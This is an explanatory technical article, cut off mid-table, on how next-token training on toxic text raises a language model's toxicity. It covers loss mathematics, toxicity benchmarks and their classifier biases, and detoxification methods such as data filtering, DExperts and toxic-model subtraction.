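# How next-token training on harmful text works against a fine-tuning goal, and how data selection and loss mixing respond

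## What next-token training rewards

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Given the start of a passage, it returns the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, where a token is a word or piece of a word. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives the example "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully", where "blue", "green" and "clear" are likely continuations, unlike "refrigerator". To generate text, a computer draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the passage and runs the model again. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it.

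Developers set these probabilities by training. The first and largest round, pre-training, uses text collected mostly from the web. Fine-tuning is a later, smaller round that gives the model some property, such as knowledge of a field or a civil tone. When fine-tuning is just more next-token training on a chosen body of text, it is usually called continued pre-training. A common goal of fine-tuning is a model that does not produce toxic text, meaning text that readers would find rude, hateful or abusive. This goal is harder to reach when the training text is itself toxic. Web text contains plenty of abuse, and a developer who wants a model to behave well after abusive prompts has some reason to train on them.

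The effect of such training on the model depends on the loss, the number that training reduces. The standard loss is the causal language modelling loss, also called the next-token loss ("causal" means that each prediction uses only earlier tokens). It is the average negative natural logarithm of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next in a training text. A token given probability 1 has a loss of 0, one given 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and one given 0.01 has a loss of 4.61. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's uncertainty was, on average, equivalent to a choice among ten equally likely tokens, so lower perplexity means that the model predicted the text better.

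*A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) states the same definition in terms of a target distribution. At each position, the loss compares the model's probabilities with a target that gives probability 1 to the observed token and 0 to all others. When the same context has two different continuations in the data, no model can match both targets, so training favors a compromise that can be derived with a few lines of algebra.

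### Why the best possible model reproduces the data's frequencies

Fix a context. Let p(y) be the share of cases in which the data continue that context with y, and let q(y) be the model's probability for y. The expected loss is

L = −Σ p(y) log q(y)

where the sum runs over all continuations. Subtracting Σ p(y) log p(y) and adding it back splits the loss into two parts:

L = −Σ p(y) log p(y) + Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)]

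The first part is the entropy of the data, H(p), which measures how varied the continuations are. Training cannot change it because it does not depend on q. The second part is the KL divergence from the data distribution to the model, KL(p‖q), which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the data's. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (Ahmed and Singh, 2026) states the result as H(p,q) = H(p) + KL(p‖q), where H(p,q) is the expected loss, also called the cross-entropy.

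The loss is therefore lowest when q = p, meaning the model gives every continuation the probability with which it occurs in the data. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) presents this as an advantage because a model trained this way has well-calibrated confidence, provided that the training data represent the task. If the data represent how people insult each other online, the model will be well calibrated about insults for the same reason.

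Training on abusive comments affects more than the passages a model memorises. Models do sometimes repeat training passages word for word, and in a small dataset where each long context occurs only once, the lowest possible training loss requires it. But a model uses the same parameters for all contexts, so what it learns from one abusive thread also affects its predictions in similar threads. It can then write new insults at roughly the rate at which people wrote other insults in similar contexts. A filter that blocked every copied sentence would leave that rate almost unchanged.

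Real models stop short of the minimum, so Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation*, tested whether a consequence of the argument still holds for them. They prove that once training has settled, the average entropy of a model's own predictions should equal its training loss. The two numbers matched closely at every size of the openly published OLMo 2 models, and the Pythia family gave the same result. They infer that pretrained models err by giving some probability to continuations outside the data, rather than by giving too much to the most common tokens. The match concerns averages, so a model can satisfy it and still be wrong about particular prompts. But it does not support the idea that imperfect training would drop the rarer and uglier parts of the data and keep the rest. After fine-tuning, the two numbers matched on the fine-tuning data but no longer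 matched on the pre-training data.

### One prompt, 70% insults

Suppose a fine-tuning set contains many replies to one prompt, say the opening of a forum comment about a rival football club, and 70% of the replies are insulting. Before fine-tuning, the model answers this prompt with an insult 10% of the time. Sort all possible replies into insulting and other, and let b be the total probability that the model gives to the insulting ones. With natural logarithms, the expected loss on this choice is

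L(b) = −0.7 ln b − 0.3 ln(1 − b)

| Model's share of insults | Loss from insulting replies | Loss from other replies | Total loss | Excess over the minimum (KL divergence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.61 | 0.03 | 1.64 | 1.03 |
| 40% | 0.64 | 0.15 | 0.79 | 0.18 |
| 70% | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.61 | 0 |

The loss is lowest, at 0.61, when the model gives the insult a 70% probability. This remaining loss is the entropy of the data, which no model can remove. At 90%, the loss rises to 0.76. Becoming seven times as likely to insult lowers the model's perplexity on the two-way choice from 5.2 at the start to 1.8 at the minimum, which is an improvement by the usual measure of language-model quality.

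The slope of the loss with respect to the model's log-odds of an insult is b − 0.7, the model's share of insults minus the data's share. When the model's share is 10%, the slope is −0.6, so a training step that lowers the loss raises the model's share of insults. The formula depends only on these two shares, so every number in the table would stay the same if "insulting" were replaced with "rhyming".

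Real replies are long and varied, so a model can lower its loss in many ways without becoming ruder, such as by getting better at spelling or at the names of players. *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (Jha, Liao and colleagues, 2026) shows in its appendix how these improvements affect the loss. It divides all completions of a prompt into any chosen set and its complement, and shows that the full KL divergence is the two-way divergence of the table plus two terms, one for how well the model matches the data inside each group. Better spelling shrinks those two terms but leaves the two-way divergence at 1.03 as long as the model produces insults 10% of the time. As the model's probability for the insulting set approaches zero, the divergence grows without limit, so a model that never insulted anyone would have an infinite loss on this data.

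### Training on the model's own output

The alternative is to train on the property the developer cares about, called an attribute. Toxicity is the main case. Attribute-driven training samples continuations of a prompt from the current model, scores each one with a classifier, and changes the parameters to make badly scoring continuations less probable. The loss computed from these scores is called an attribute loss. *CFL* (Madhavan, Garg and colleagues, 2023) states that this loss conflicts with next-token loss when the fine-tuning data is toxic. It used about 25 sampled continuations per prompt.

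*On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) compares the gradients of next-token training and reward-based training. Both are averages of the directions in parameter space that make particular replies more probable. Next-token training averages over the fixed replies in the dataset and gives each the same weight, whatever it contains. Reward-based training averages over replies sampled from the model and multiplies each reply's direction by its reward, so a reply with a negative reward becomes less probable. A human-written insult in the dataset therefore makes insults more probable under next-token training, but has no effect under reward-based training unless it is part of a prompt.

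Sampling from the model can miss rare behavior. If the model insults 10% of the time, 25 samples contain two or three insults on average to learn from. If it insults once in a thousand samples, about 97.5% of batches of 25 contain none, so training on those batches can't address the problem. The advantage of sampling is that the samples come from the distribution that users will meet. A low next-token loss measures how well the model predicts human text, and Ahmed and Singh cite a worst-case bound that allows even a small divergence per token to produce a large mismatch in entropy when the model generates long text from its own output.

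A high attribute score doesn't mean the writing is good. For example, a model could answer every prompt with "the the the" without being impolite. Developers therefore usually subtract from the score a penalty for distance from the original model, measured as a KL divergence and multiplied by a constant β. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard reason for this penalty, which is that a model trained only to maximise a learned score may exploit the scorer's errors.

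### The two target distributions

With the penalty in place, attribute-driven training also has an exact optimum. Jha and colleagues derive it for language models, and *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (2025) reaches the same formula in work on diffusion models, a different kind of generative model. Write m(y | x) for the probability that the original model gave to reply y after prompt x, and r(x, y) for the reward. The two targets are then:

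Next-token training: q(y | x) = p(y | x), the data distribution.

Attribute-driven training: q(y | x) ∝ m(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β), the original model reweighted by the reward.

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so after the multiplication the results are rescaled to sum to 1. Suppose an insult has reward −1 and any other reply has reward 0. With β = 0.5, the 10% share of insults in the football example falls to about 1.5%. As β shrinks toward 0, so does that share, and the target approaches the original model restricted to acceptable text. The acceptable replies keep their proportions to one another, and each becomes a little more probable because the probability once given to insults is now spread among them.

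Only the first target depends on the data's replies, and only the second depends on the original model's behaviour. Whether the two methods change the rate of insults in the same direction depends on how the share of insulting replies in the data compares with the model's. If none of the dataset's replies to the football prompt is insulting, next-token training and attribute training both lower the model's 10% towards zero. The resulting models may still differ in other ways, since next-token training imitates the style and subjects of the dataset while attribute training keeps those of the original model. But a developer can use both methods at once without either undoing the other's effect on insults.

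If 5% of the replies in the data are insulting, next-token training lowers the model's rate of insulting replies until it reaches 5%, then works against any further reduction. Data can therefore set a floor on that rate even when it is much cleaner than the model's current output. When the data has a higher rate of insults than the model, such as 70% in the data and 10% in the model's output, the two methods oppose each other from the first step.

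The two kinds of training minimise divergences in opposite directions, which shows how strongly they conflict. Next-token training minimises KL(p‖q), an average over the data, which becomes infinite when the model gives no probability to something the data contain. Attribute training with the penalty minimises the divergence from the model to its target, an average over the model's own samples. If the target excludes insults altogether, this divergence is infinite for any model that gives them some probability. No model can then have a finite value for both divergences on the football data, which contain insults. A softer reward makes both values finite and a compromise possible, though their optima remain far apart.

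Next-token training rewards the model only for predicting tokens on which the developer computes the loss. With loss masking, the developer leaves harmful tokens visible as context but computes no loss on them, so training doesn't reward the model for predicting them.

### Measuring toxicity

Studying the conflict in experiments requires a measure of how toxic a model's output is. Most of the literature uses the one from *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020), which collected about 100,000 sentence openings from English web text and scored text with the Perspective API, a free online classifier from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. The API gives a short text a toxicity score from 0 to 1, which estimates how likely readers are to find the text rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to leave a discussion. *RealToxicityPrompts* counts a text as toxic if it scores 0.5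 or higher.

RealToxicityPrompts samples 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt and scores their toxicity. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scores 0.5 or more. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest score among the 25, averaged over prompts. On non-toxic prompts, OpenAI's GPT-3, a leading model of 2020, had a toxicity probability of 0.50 and an expected maximum toxicity of 0.52. On toxic prompts, the figures were 0.87 and 0.75.

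Both measures depend on the worst of 25 continuations, but readers often take them for rates. If every prompt carried the same risk, a model would reach a toxicity probability of 0.50 with only 2.7% of its continuations toxic. At 10% it would reach 0.93, and at 70% practically 1. A model that went from 10% to 70% insults on every prompt, the full change in the worked example, would thus move by only seven points on toxicity probability. The measure is sensitive to differences among fairly clean models but barely distinguishes between bad ones.

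The scores are less reliable than their two decimal places suggest. Gehman and colleagues compared them with their own judgments and found 88% agreement on 100 web documents, but only 80% on 100 texts generated by GPT-2, the kind of text the benchmark is meant for. They also read the score as the probability that a text is toxic, because Jigsaw had calibrated it. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 241 papers that use or study the service, disputes that reading. Jigsaw normalised the scores against a set in which half of the texts were toxic, a far higher share than in ordinary text. Where only 5% of texts are toxic, a score of 0.5 that is exactly right for the half-toxic set corresponds to a probability of about 5%, assuming that the toxic and the harmless texts are otherwise of the same kinds in both places.

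Some of the errors are systematic. Classifiers rely heavily on surface features such as swearwords, dialect markers and the names of groups, and in Jigsaw's early tests the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), models trained on widely used hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive. The same review attributes part of the problem to the annotators. Those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate that dialect as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

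Other classifiers show the same bias. *How AI Fails* (2025) reports a benchmark in which the open model toxic-bert gave samples of African American English an average toxicity score of 0.28, against 0.15 for standard English. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) found that 18 of 19 general-purpose language models also rated speakers of African American Vernacular English as more toxic.

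An attribute loss lowers the probability of whatever the classifier flags, including harmless dialect. If the same classifier then grades the result, suppressing that dialect counts as an improvement. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026) lists the suppression of legitimate dialect and identity expression among the field's persistent problems.

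Toxicity scores also changed over time. Jigsaw retrained the Perspective API repeatedly, often without notice, so the same text could score differently from one year to the next. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the original prompts in February 2023 and found that the number counted as toxic had dropped from 21,744 to 11,676. One detoxification method had published an expected maximum toxicity of 33.2% months earlier, and the same generations now scored 23.6%. Rescoring affected some models more than others. Of the 37 models in HELM, a public benchmark, 13 changed value on one toxicity measure, which changed 24 positions in the ranking. The study also found that the original benchmark's paper counts a score of exactly 0.5 as toxic, while its code does not.

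Toxicity figures from different papers therefore cannot be compared directly. Comparisons between models that one team scored at one time are much safer, which is why Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, reran and rescored every method they compared with their own. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service closes on December 31, 2026. After that, nobody will be able to score a new model's output on the same scale, although Hartmann and colleagues have published the service's scores for 5.9 million text snippets as a fixed reference.

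## GPT-2 trained further on toxic and on non-toxic web text

The paper that introduced RealToxicityPrompts gave the first clear measurement of this effect. Gehman and colleagues continued pre-training two copies of the smallest GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019. They used text from OpenWebText, an open reconstruction of GPT-2's training corpus with about 8 million web documents. They scored the documents for toxicity, then trained one copy on the most toxic 2% and the other on the least toxic 2%, about 150,000 documents each. Neither set shared a document with the test prompts. The toxic set had an average score of 0.59, and practically every document in it reached the 0.5 threshold. The average in the clean set was 0.02, and no document scored above 0.03. Both copies trained for three passes over their sets with the ordinary next-token loss.

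The first three columns below give toxicity probability, and the last gives perplexity on a held-out sample of the web text OpenAI collected to train GPT-2.

| Model | No prompt | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.88 | 18.04 |
| After toxic text | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.96 | 18.53 |
| After clean text | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 18.57 |

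The column without a prompt is the easiest to interpret because every sample starts from the same context, a bare start-of-text marker. All 25 samples therefore have the same probability r of being toxic, and the toxicity probability equals 1 − (1 − r)^25. Solving for r gives 1.6% for GPT-2. Further training on the toxic set raised r about sixfold, to 10%, while training on the clean set cut it to about a quarter of its original value, 0.4%.

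The rate was only ten percent even though nearly all the training documents count as toxic. A few passages can make a whole document count as toxic, and the models wrote at most 20 tokens at a time. Gehman and colleagues found that even within single sentences, toxicity is usually confined to one half. Next-token training pulls the model towards the rate at which short stretches of these documents are toxic, which is well below the rate for whole documents.

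The toxic-trained copy was also less toxic after a harmless prompt (0.77) than with no prompt (0.93). With no prompt, it begins the kind of document it was trained on, whereas a harmless opening makes other kinds of document more likely. The original GPT-2 was more toxic after a harmless prompt than with no prompt, probably because of how the benchmark was built. Half of the benchmark's source sentences scored as toxic, but only about a fifth of its prompts did, so more than a third of the "non-toxic" prompts are the harmless first halves of toxic sentences.

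The experiment has two weaknesses. Documents at the two ends of a toxicity ranking presumably differ in subject and genre as well as toxicity, and the same classifier was used both to choose the training text and to grade the output. Gehman and colleagues warn that filtering with this classifier could remove text by African American authors. But extra training alone doesn't explain the results. A third copy, trained on a random sample of documents with toxicity labels attached, stayed fairly close to the original, at 0.26 without a prompt. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied the share of toxic data in pre-training, using OLMo-1B-style models. More toxic data again made the base model more toxic, but also made the toxicity easier to remove afterwards.

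### Why perplexity hardly changed

By the usual measure of quality, the two retrained copies are almost the same model. Their perplexities differ by 0.04, and the toxic one has the slightly better score. Both are about half a point worse than the original. Since the two copies share that loss, its cause is probably something they have in common, such as three passes over a narrow slice of a somewhat different corpus. (OpenWebText and GPT-2's own training text overlap by only about 29%.)

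The two-way divergence from the previous section shows how little a change in toxicity has to cost. Suppose that 1.6% of 20-token stretches in ordinary web text are toxic, the same as GPT-2's own rate. A model that raises its rate to 10% then adds at least

0.016 ln(0.016 / 0.10) + 0.984 ln(0.984 / 0.90) ≈ 0.06

to its expected loss on each stretch. Spread over 20 tokens this is 0.003 per token, which would raise a perplexity of 18.04 to 18.09. Lowering the rate to 0.4% would raise it to 18.05. These are minimum costs, since a model may get worse in other ways at the same time. But they mean that a sixfold increase in toxic output can cost a tenth of what both copies lost for other reasons.

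The toxic-trained copy ought also to predict abusive documents better than before, but there are too few of them for the gain to show, and most words in abusive text are ordinary words. Gehman and colleagues estimate that 4.3% of the documents in GPT-2's training corpus are toxic. If toxic training had lowered the loss by 0.2 on every token of that 4.3%, a large improvement, the overall average loss would have fallen by less than 0.01 and the perplexity to about 17.9.

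Gehman and colleagues used their perplexity figures to argue that detoxification had not damaged the model's command of language, and the figures support that. But perplexity measures how well a model predicts human text, not what it writes itself, so it can't show whether training has made a model more abusive or less. A developer who looked only at perplexity would have had no reason to prefer one model to the other. Testing only on non-toxic documents doesn't help, since perplexity there was 20.78 after training on toxic text and 20.79 after training on non-toxic text. A held-out set of toxic documents should separate the two, but the model trained on toxic text would get the lower, and nominally better, perplexity.

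### Toxic prompts after clean training

Clean text was one of the most effective of the methods that the paper compared. Yet toxic prompts still drew at least one toxic continuation in 25 from the clean-trained copy 59% of the time. The form of the loss explains why. Over a whole training set it is a weighted sum,

L = Σ d(x) L(x)

where d(x) is the share of positions at which context x occurs and L(x) is the expected loss on what follows it. An openly abusive opening hardly ever occurs in documents that score 0.03 or less, so its weight is close to zero. Whatever the model does after such an opening has almost no effect on the loss, and training gives no direct reason to change it. Any change has to come indirectly, through the parameters that the model uses for all contexts.

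Assuming that all toxic prompts carry equal risk, and that all non-toxic prompts do too, further training on non-toxic text lowered the rate of toxic continuations from about 8% to 3.5% after toxic prompts and from 2.6% to 1% after non-toxic ones. These estimates are rough because prompts do differ in risk, but they suggest that the training cut toxicity by a little more than half in both cases. A toxic prompt still made a toxic continuation about three times as likely as a non-toxic prompt did, so the model had become less toxic in general without learning a particular way to respond to toxic prompts.

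Gehman and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised toxic passages in pre-training, or that toxic examples may be harder to unlearn because they are more salient. They also found 327 prompts that led every model they tested, including the detoxified ones, to produce text with a toxicity score of 0.9. Some of these prompts look innocent and end in an opening quotation mark or a phrase such as "full of".

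The same weakness appears with sentiment. In *DExperts*, Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) continued the pre-training of GPT-2 Large on the most positive 2% of OpenWebText. On neutral prompts, the share of positive continuations rose from 50% to 77%. On prompts that the original model had continued negatively 25 times out of 25, only 14% of the retrained model's continuations were positive.

The toxicity of newer models' output still depends heavily on the prompt. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu, 2026) reports a toxicity figure of 99% on toxic prompts and 20% on non-toxic ones for Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model from Meta. For the version that Meta trained further to follow instructions, the figures are 63% and 3%. With this further training, too, the figure fell by a much larger proportion on non-toxic prompts than on toxic ones. The study defines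 its percentage loosely and uses a different set of prompts, so its figures are informative only when compared with each other.

### Subtracting a model of toxic text

Liu and colleagues argue that training can steer a model only towards the text it is shown, never away from other text. This holds for next-token training, though not for attribute-driven training. Their alternative uses a second model trained on toxic text, which would be a poor product but learns which words toxic writers favour. While the main model is generating, a developer can lower the probability of the words that the toxic model prefers.

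Park and Rudzicz (2022), in *Detoxifying Language Models with a Toxic Corpus*, give a simple version of this. They scored a third of OpenWebText and continued the pre-training of one copy of GPT-2 on the most toxic 5%, and of another on the most toxic 2%. To generate text, the computer then repeats these steps for every token:

1. Run the main model and the toxic model on the prompt and the text so far. Call the probabilities they give to a word w p(w) and t(w).
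2. Compute the difference Δ = p(w) − t(w) for every word in the vocabulary.
3. Where Δ is zero or positive, keep p(w). Where it is negative, multiply p(w) by e^(100Δ).
4. Rescale the results to sum to 1 and draw the next word.

If the main model gives a word a 5% probability and the toxic model gives it 8%, then Δ is −0.03 and the multiplier is e^(−3), or about 0.05. The word's probability drops to about 0.25% before rescaling.

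Park and Rudzicz tested the method on 1,225 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts that had drawn highly toxic text from all five of the untreated models in the original study. They counted the share of prompts whose continuation scored 0.5 or more for toxicity, a different measure from the worst of 25. Plain GPT-2 produced toxic text on 38.9% of the prompts. Subtracting the model trained on the most toxic 5% lowered this to 29.5%, while training a copy on the least toxic 5% lowered it much further, to 11.2%. When they used the clean-trained copy as the main model and subtracted the model trained on the most toxic 2%, the rate fell to 5.75%, about half the rate from clean training alone. They report no measure of fluency, so any loss of quality is unknown.

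DExperts uses two helpers, an "expert" trained on non-toxic comments and an "anti-expert" trained on toxic ones. If m(w), c(w) and t(w) are the probabilities from the main model, the expert and the anti-expert, the new probability is

q(w) ∝ m(w) · [c(w) / t(w)]^α

with α = 2 in the main experiments. The rule applies only to words that the main model already finds fairly likely, so it can't promote nonsense that the anti-expert happens to dislike. It has the same form as the attribute-driven target in the previous section, m · exp(r / β), with r = ln[c(w) / t(w)] as the reward and β = 1/α. The reward here comes from two models that have each done nothing but imitate text, and it applies to one word at a time instead of a whole reply. In a simpler variant the main model also serves as the expert, so that c = m and the method needs only toxic text.

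Using a ratio instead of a difference changes which words suffer. The table applies both rules to two invented cases.

| Word | Main model | Toxic model | Multiplier from the difference rule | Multiplier from the ratio rule (toxic model only, α = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common word | 30% | 33% | 0.05 | 0.83 |
| Rare slur | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.67 | 0.04 |

The difference rule cuts a common word's probability to nearly zero when the two models differ only slightly on it, yet it leaves most of the probability of a slur that is five times as likely under the toxic model as under the non-toxic one. The ratio rule does the reverse, which seems closer to what a developer would want.

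Liu and colleagues tested DExperts with GPT-2 Large on 10,000 non-toxic prompts. Toxicity probability fell from 0.52 to 0.13 with both the expert and the anti-expert, and to 0.19 with the anti-expert alone. Continued pre-training on clean web text lowered it to 0.36. Generating from the expert alone lowered it only to 0.46, so most of the benefit came from the contrast between the expert and the anti-expert.

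High perplexity under a larger model suggests awkward writing. The generated text's perplexity rose from 25 to 32 with both helpers, about the same as after clean-text training, but to 52 with the anti-expert alone. Human raters compared pairs of continuations for 120 prompts and found DExperts as fluent as GPT-2. They judged its text the less toxic of the two more often than the reverse, but only by about 10%. The gap looks smaller than in the automatic scores partly because a single continuation of a harmless prompt is seldom toxic.

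The method needs little data. Helpers trained on about 650 comments each, which took about three minutes on one graphics processor, matched the best competing method. Small helpers could also steer a large model. Helpers built from the smallest GPT-2 reduced toxicity as well as those built from the largest. The same helpers reduced GPT-3 Ada's toxicity from 0.52 to 0.11, though the team could access that model only through OpenAI's online service.

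### Later reruns

Two later papers, *UniDetox* (Lu, Isonuma and colleagues, 2025) and *Detoxification for LLM* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), reran the toxic-model-only variant on larger models from 2022 and 2023. Both used prompts about social groups and the open classifier Detoxify, and their results were nearly the same. The figures below are from *Detoxification for LLM* and cover the kinds of toxicity that the toxic model had seen in training.

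| Main model | Toxicity probability, before and after | Perplexity of output, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 0.59 → 0.45 | 7.5 → 10.6 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.79 → 0.60 | 16.7 → 26.7 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.59 → 0.29 | 10.7 → 28.2 |

Subtraction still works on these models, but less well than on GPT-2 in the original tests, and the largest reduction came with the largest loss of fluency. Tuning may explain some of the variation, because Lu and colleagues set a much looser limit on the rise in perplexity for Falcon than for LLaMA2. They also found that no single strength setting suited every model. The same setting gave a perplexity of 26 for OPT's output and 69 for GPT-2 XL's.

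A related method, task arithmetic, works with parameters instead of probabilities. It finds how training on toxic text changed a model's parameters, then applies a fraction of that change in reverse. In the same tests, it beat DExperts on OPT but left LLaMA2's toxicity unchanged at 0.58.

Both methods need a toxic model that shares the main model's vocabulary, and task arithmetic also needs the same architecture, so each new family of models needs its own toxic model. Lu and colleagues get around this by subtracting only once. They use GPT-2 and a toxic copy of it to generate text to which the toxic copy assigns low probability, then train other models on that text with the ordinary next-token loss. This halved LLaMA2's toxicity probability, from 0.58 to 0.29, without raising perplexity. But the output became more repetitive, and accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge,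 fell from 42% to 36%. Subtraction accounted for only part of the improvement. On Falcon, training on plain GPT-2 output lowered toxicity from 0.60 to 0.46, while training on the text made by subtraction lowered it to 0.33.

Other results suggest that the benefit depends on the setting. Shao and colleagues used a small toxic model to help larger ones rewrite hateful text, and found subtraction "nearly ineffective" when the larger model had 7 billion parameters. That model may have followed the instruction to rewrite politely so well that subtraction could add little. Saglam and Kalogerias reran DExperts on GPT-2 Large with sampling set to pick the most likely word almost every time. On nearly the same hard prompts that Park and Rudzicz used, the share with at least one toxic continuation in three fell only from 64% to 56%. They did not try DExperts on newer models because the available version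 was built around GPT-2.

They did measure a newer model, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B from 2025, without any treatment. With 25 ordinary samples per prompt, it produced toxic text on 64% of these prompts, compared with 99% for GPT-2 Large. The comparison somewhat favors Qwen3-4B, since the prompts were chosen because GPT-2 and its contemporaries failed on them.

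## Removing, rewriting or keeping harmful text

The subtraction methods don't remove what the main model has learned from toxic text. A developer can also act earlier, by choosing the text that the model trains on. The usual choice is still to leave harmful text out. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes automated filters that removed sexual content and personal data from the pre-training corpus. Next-token training teaches a model to imitate its data, so a model trained on less harmful text should produce less of it. But any filter also removes text that the developer wanted to keep.

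### Filtering documents by toxicity score

*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model from scratch on C4, a large collection of cleaned web pages, and three more on filtered versions of it. Each filter removed every document whose Perspective API toxicity score exceeded a threshold. The last two columns give the next-token loss on held-out documents.

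| Highest score kept | Documents kept | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Loss on documents scoring below 0.1 | Loss on documents scoring 0.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 0.44 | 0.87 | 2.30 | 2.62 |
| 0.2 | 85% | 0.28 | 0.63 | 2.33 | 3.16 |
| 0.1 | 57% | 0.20 | 0.56 | 2.32 | 3.28 |
| 0.05 | 22% | 0.17 | 0.41 | 2.47 | 3.52 |

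C4 was already fairly clean. Only 0.6% of its documents score 0.5 or more for toxicity, compared with 4.3% in GPT-2's training corpus, so even the loosest filter removed about 24 non-toxic documents for every toxic one. Still, if all toxic prompts carry the same risk, the loosest filter cut the share of toxic continuations after them from 7.8% to 3.9%, and the strictest cut it to 2.1%.

Yet a model trained only on documents with toxicity scores of 0.05 or lower still produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts for 41% of toxic prompts. Gehman and colleagues found the same weakness in GPT-2 after training it on clean text. In both cases, the cause was that abusive openings have almost no weight in the loss. Insults also consist largely of ordinary words, which a model can learn from harmless documents.

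A higher loss on toxic documents is mostly what the developer wants, since a model that gives abuse a low probability predicts it badly. A higher loss on clean documents is the real drawback. That loss hardly changed with the first two filters but rose by 0.17, or 7%, with the strictest, the 0.05 filter. This is probably because the clean test set includes all documents scoring below 0.1. The 0.1 filter keeps every training document in that range, while the 0.05 filter drops about 60% of them, so most of the "clean" test documents score higher than anything the model trained on with the 0.05 filter.

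The model trained with the strictest filter was about as good at prediction overall as an unfiltered model less than a third of its size, with 417 million parameters. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, it scored 35%, compared with 42% for the smaller model and 50% for the full-size unfiltered model.

Welbl and colleagues also tried filtering the output. They sampled up to four continuations from the model trained on unfiltered data and kept the first that passed a separate classifier, or the best of the four if none did. Toxicity probability fell to 0.31 on toxic prompts and 0.05 on non-toxic ones, lower than with any of the data filters. This method needs up to four times the computation for each reply. Combining it with the strictest data filter reduced toxicity probability on toxic prompts to 0.08.

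Human raters agreed that the filtered models were less toxic. But after strong detoxification, they judged most of the text that still scored above 0.75 to be harmless. The word "gay" appeared in 4% of the unfiltered model's flagged continuations and 30% of the most strictly filtered model's. Part of the remaining toxicity in the table is therefore classifier error, and tightening the filter further would mostly remove harmless mentions of minorities.

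### Dialect and mentions of minorities

Filtering training data with a biased classifier biases the model too. When Welbl and colleagues scored a sample of tweets for toxicity, 28% of those in African American English scored above 0.5, compared with 15% of those in White-aligned English, the variety closest to standard usage. African American English was already scarce in C4, at about 0.07% of documents. The model trained without filtering had a loss of 5.53 on the African American English tweets and 4.77 on the White-aligned ones, and filtering widened the gap.

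Filtering also created a gap in how well the model predicted Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors. The unfiltered model's losses were nearly equal, at 3.412 for men and 3.414 for women, but filtering raised the loss more for women. Among four ethnic groups, the unfiltered model had its lowest loss on sentences about Hispanic Americans, and filtering raised that loss the most.

In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) detoxified GPT-2 Medium by further training on non-toxic comments and by several methods that act during generation. To control for possible differences in subject between dialects, they used harmless tweets in African American English that each had an equivalent in White-aligned English. The further training and both generation methods that alter the model's probabilities raised perplexity disproportionately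 on African American English and on tweets mentioning minority identities. One generation method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on White-aligned English and by 4.3 on the identity tweets. Crowdworkers who compared continuations found that all the detoxified models tended to change the subject after prompts in African American English.

Xu and colleagues trace this to two causes in the labeled data. Annotators who don't know the dialect mistake it for abuse, and the names of minority groups are unusually common in text correctly labeled toxic because much real abuse targets those groups. By removing the examples labeled toxic, a developer also removes text containing the dialect and these names. Next-token training on the rest then makes both less probable, as it does insults.

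The loss can badly understate such damage, as Welbl and colleagues prove for filters on a model's output. Suppose a filter accepts flagged texts with a small probability ε and accepts everything else. If the model gave a flagged text x the probability p(x), the filtered system gives it p(x)·ε/Z, where Z is the overall acceptance rate. Since Z is at most 1, the text keeps at least a fraction ε of its old probability. Its total loss therefore rises by at most −ln ε, which is −(ln ε)/n per token for a text of n tokens. With ε = 10⁻⁸ and 500 tokens, that is 0.037 per token, although the system would almost never produce the text. A filter that blocked almost every mention of women could therefore barely change the measured loss, so a small loss gap doesn't rule out bias, although a large one is evidence of it.

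### Training on the model's own filtered text

The filter can also be applied to text that the model has written. Wang, Ping and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Limits of Domain-Adaptive Training for Detoxifying Large-Scale Language Models*, had a model generate 100,000 documents, kept the half that the Perspective API scored as less toxic, and trained the model on that half with the ordinary next-token loss. They compared this with training on the least toxic 2% of a web corpus, which gave three times as many documents. The table shows toxicity probability over all prompts and perplexity on held-out pre-training text for a 1.3-billion-parameter model.

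| Further training | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 10.18 |
| Filtered web text | 43% | 10.40 |
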